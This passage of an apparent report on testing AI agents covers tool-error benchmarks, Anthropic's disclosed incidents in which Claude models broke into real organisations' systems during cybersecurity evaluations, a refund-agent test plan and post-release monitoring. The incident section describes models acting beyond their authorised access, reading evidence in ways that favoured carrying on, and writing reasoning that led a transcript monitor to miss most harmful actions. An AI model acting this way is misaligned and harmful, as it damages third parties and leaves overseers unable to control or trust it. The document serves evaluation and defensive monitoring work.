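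| Part altered | Example | Average fall | Fall for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | A typing error in the request | Under 5 | 5 |
| Actions | A second tool with the same name and the wrong inputs | 10–20 | 16 |
| Rewards | A tool whose name suggests it is cheap, although its description lists a higher cost | About 40 | 33 |
| Transitions | The first call returns an error, such as a timeout | About 30 | 28 |

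The changes to rewards alter the names and descriptions that an agent uses to judge which tool is cheaper or faster, but not what counts as success. Models often judged by the name. A tester who tried only typing errors and rewordings would have concluded that these agents were robust.

Larger models did not reliably cope better with tool errors. LoopTool's accuracy fell by 30 points in the 8-billion-parameter version and by 40 points in the 32-billion-parameter version. Each drop could be off by about seven points, so it is safer to conclude that size didn't help than that it hurt. Apart from o4-mini, all the models tested have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and current leading models may do much better.

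When one of the 3-billion-parameter models failed after a tool error, it made the wrong call in 53 percent of cases and gave up without a second call in the other 47 percent. Zhou and colleagues then trained the same base model on tasks with altered observations, actions and rewards, but no tool errors. It still failed fewer tasks with tool errors, 702 instead of 808, mainly because it gave up less often.

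However, an agent in this benchmark gets full credit for repeating the correct call after an error. Retrying is right if the first call never ran, but if the call ran and only the reply was lost, retrying performs the action twice. Because each task is a single request, the benchmark also can't show whether an agent that recovers from an error has lost track of the rest of a longer job.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

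Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's computers. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access. They did have access, because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search.

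The testers therefore had the same false belief as the models. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of that month had not noticed anything either.

The July account called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, partly because the models had described the systems as simulated in their written reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised that judgement in September, after further experiments. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the beliefs they stated.

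Each model misunderstood its situation in its own way.

| Model | False belief | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | It treated 1% of tool results as signs of a real system; separate copies shown the same results one at a time judged 79% to be real |
| An internal research model | It was inside a complete replica of the internet | While it was considering the question, it read 31% of the evidence as real; a separate copy read 66% as real |
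| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had agreed to take part in the exercise | Asked during the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission 75% of the time |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | Asked what they were, it never answered that they were unrelated to the exercise |

The comparison for Mythos 5 is strong evidence that the model had the facts available and didn't use them. Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it settled on a harmful plan. Adding signs that the network was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said the network was or might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model went ahead with the plan about 45 percent of the time, with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from carrying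 out the plan, and in 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Reminders of the task's limits became less effective within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of reruns when a reminder was the last thing in the context, but in only 40 percent when three more of its own turns followed the reminder. A test that puts the rules in the prompt and ends after a few steps would not detect this decline.

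A single run was also misleading. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it had identified by then, recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic later reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs.

Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem because they never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. In an exercise Anthropic has since built to fill this gap, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, this time correctly, so the test can't show what the newer models would do on a real network. Anthropic suggests that because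 training mostly takes place in simulations, it may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

All of this is a developer's assessment of its own models, and language models did much of the labelling. METR has agreed to investigate independently. The faulty connection is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

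### A test plan for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds of up to $200. The agent can read orders, send payments, email customers and keep notes. The shop has a test copy of its systems, and the testers have written 20 typical requests. They should first confirm by technical means that the copy can't reach the real payment service or send real emails. Telling the agent that it is in a test doesn't replace this check, as the Anthropic incidents show.

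The table sets out eight parts of a plan. The costs count every request the agent has to handle.

| Test | Cost | Failure it exposes | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied hidden records | 160 requests, and a list of facts that might matter | Refunding an order in full when a colleague has already refunded part of it | Facts nobody listed, and many combinations of three or more |
| Memory from earlier work | 160 requests | Trusting an old or false note | Notes that build up over months |
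| Silent side effects | 40 requests, and a copy with the shop's automatic workflows running | Paying a refund that another program also pays | Workflows nobody knows about |
| Failed and delayed tools | 80 requests, and a fake payment service | Paying twice, or promising money that never arrives | Faults nobody thought to simulate |
| Matched short and long sessions | 840 requests | Getting worse as a session goes on | The reason it gets worse |
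| Restarts midway | 60 requests, and control of the harness | Repeating a payment or dropping a half-finished request | A restart that coincides with another fault |
| Checks of the true final state | No extra requests, but a list of permitted changes for each one | Any wrong change to the records, whether or not the agent reports it | Harm outside the records, such as a misleading email |
| Separate counts of costly failures | 3,000 requests to support a limit of 0.1% | Rare, expensive mistakes that an average hides | Kinds of failure nobody defined |

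The testers list yes-or-no facts in the hidden records that might matter, such as whether the customer paid partly by gift card or has disputed the payment. If the list has no more than 35 facts, eight well-chosen starting states can cover all four combinations of any two facts. Running the 20 requests from each starting state takes 160 runs. The list can also include problems that the other tests examine separately, such as a false note or a payment fault, so that the same 160 runs cover pairs of them. The testers should then add by hand any larger combination that has caused trouble before.

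These tests contain far more unusual cases than the shop will see, so the average score doesn't predict how often the agent will succeed in use. If the agent handles 98 percent of ordinary requests and 40 percent of disputed ones, and half the test cases are disputed, it will score 69 percent. If in use only one order in 500 is disputed, it will succeed about 98 percent of the time. The testers should report both rates and weight them by how often each kind of case occurs in use.

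To test memory, testers run each request with a correct note about the customer, with a false note that the refund has already gone out, and with no note. An agent that checks the payment records should do equally well in all three cases. The testers also run five chains of 20 requests without resetting anything between requests, which can reveal bad notes they would not have thought to plant. An early mistake can spoil the rest of a chain, so these 100 requests may give little more independent evidence than five separate requests would.

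A test could include a side effect such as a program that automatically refunds customers when the warehouse scans a returned parcel. The agent looks up the order, finds no refund and sends one, and an hour later the scan triggers a second refund. Running each request with the program on and off shows whether the program causes the failure.

The fake payment service should lose some requests, carry out others but lose the reply, hold some for ten minutes before paying, and receive some twice. AgentRobustBench covers only the case where the agent should try again. Li's results for lost replies and delayed requests differed so much that a test with only one kind of fault could make the same agent look safe or dangerous, depending on the fault.

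In the matched sessions, the agent handles each request once at the start of a session and once after 40 others, with identical order records both times. Of the run-based comparisons, this one costs the most to run because each long session involves 41 requests. If the agent does worse in the long sessions, the testers can repeat some of them with any earlier mistakes corrected, as Sinha and colleagues did with their edited histories, to see whether those mistakes caused the drop.

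To test restarts, testers stop the harness just before the payment, just after it, and just after the email to the customer, restoring the last checkpoint each time. A payment made before the restart should appear exactly once in the payment records afterwards.

In each of these tests, the testers compare the payments, orders, outgoing emails and stored notes before and after the run, and fail any run with a change that isn't on the permitted list. They need to check again after the longest simulated delay, or they will miss a duplicate payment that was still pending when the run ended. They should also keep the log of calls to catch attempts that the software blocked.

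Finally, they count costly failures separately. Suppose one agent unnecessarily passes five of every 100 requests to a person, at $5 each, for a total of $25. Another does this with four requests and sends a $150 refund to the wrong customer on a fifth, for a total of $170. Both have a success rate of 95 percent. Showing that wrong payments happen less than once in 1,000 requests takes 3,000 requests without a wrong payment, more than twice the 1,340 requests that the first six tests need together. Those 3,000 should also resemble the shop's real mix of orders, unlike the deliberately awkward cases.

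### Watching the agent after release

The real systems contain hidden facts that no test copy has, so the shop should keep testing once the agent is working with the real systems. It could begin with a trial on real orders in which the agent proposes refunds and staff decide, which carries little risk. But the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own actions in this trial, so the trial can't show how it would recover from mistakes such as sending a payment twice or writing an incorrect note.

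Once the agent is sending payments, ordinary code can compare every refund with its order and flag duplicates and overpayments, but it catches only the failures that somebody has written a rule for. Human reviewers can notice unexpected failures, but they check far fewer refunds. If the agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and gets ten badly wrong, a reviewer who reads a random 100 has about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Complaints won't reliably reveal the errors that reviewers miss, because customers who receive too much money have little reason to report it.

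Pan and colleagues warn that incident counts can't be converted into a failure rate without a record of how much the system was used. If an agent made five duplicate payments in 10,000 refunds in March and eight in 20,000 refunds in April, its failure rate fell from 0.05 to 0.04 percent even though the number of incidents rose.

A shop could also have a second model read the agent's transcripts. Anthropic tried this on the incidents, using a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated and the monitor accepted this. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The research model's reasoning, however, helped the monitor, which found the problem only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. It is therefore worth running such a monitor both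 with and without the agent's reasoning.

Even a thorough search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 runs but missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Most monitoring also finds a failure only after it has happened. The shop could hold each refund for an hour to give its checks time to stop a duplicate. Holding refunds would not help if the agent had already emailed one customer's address to another customer.
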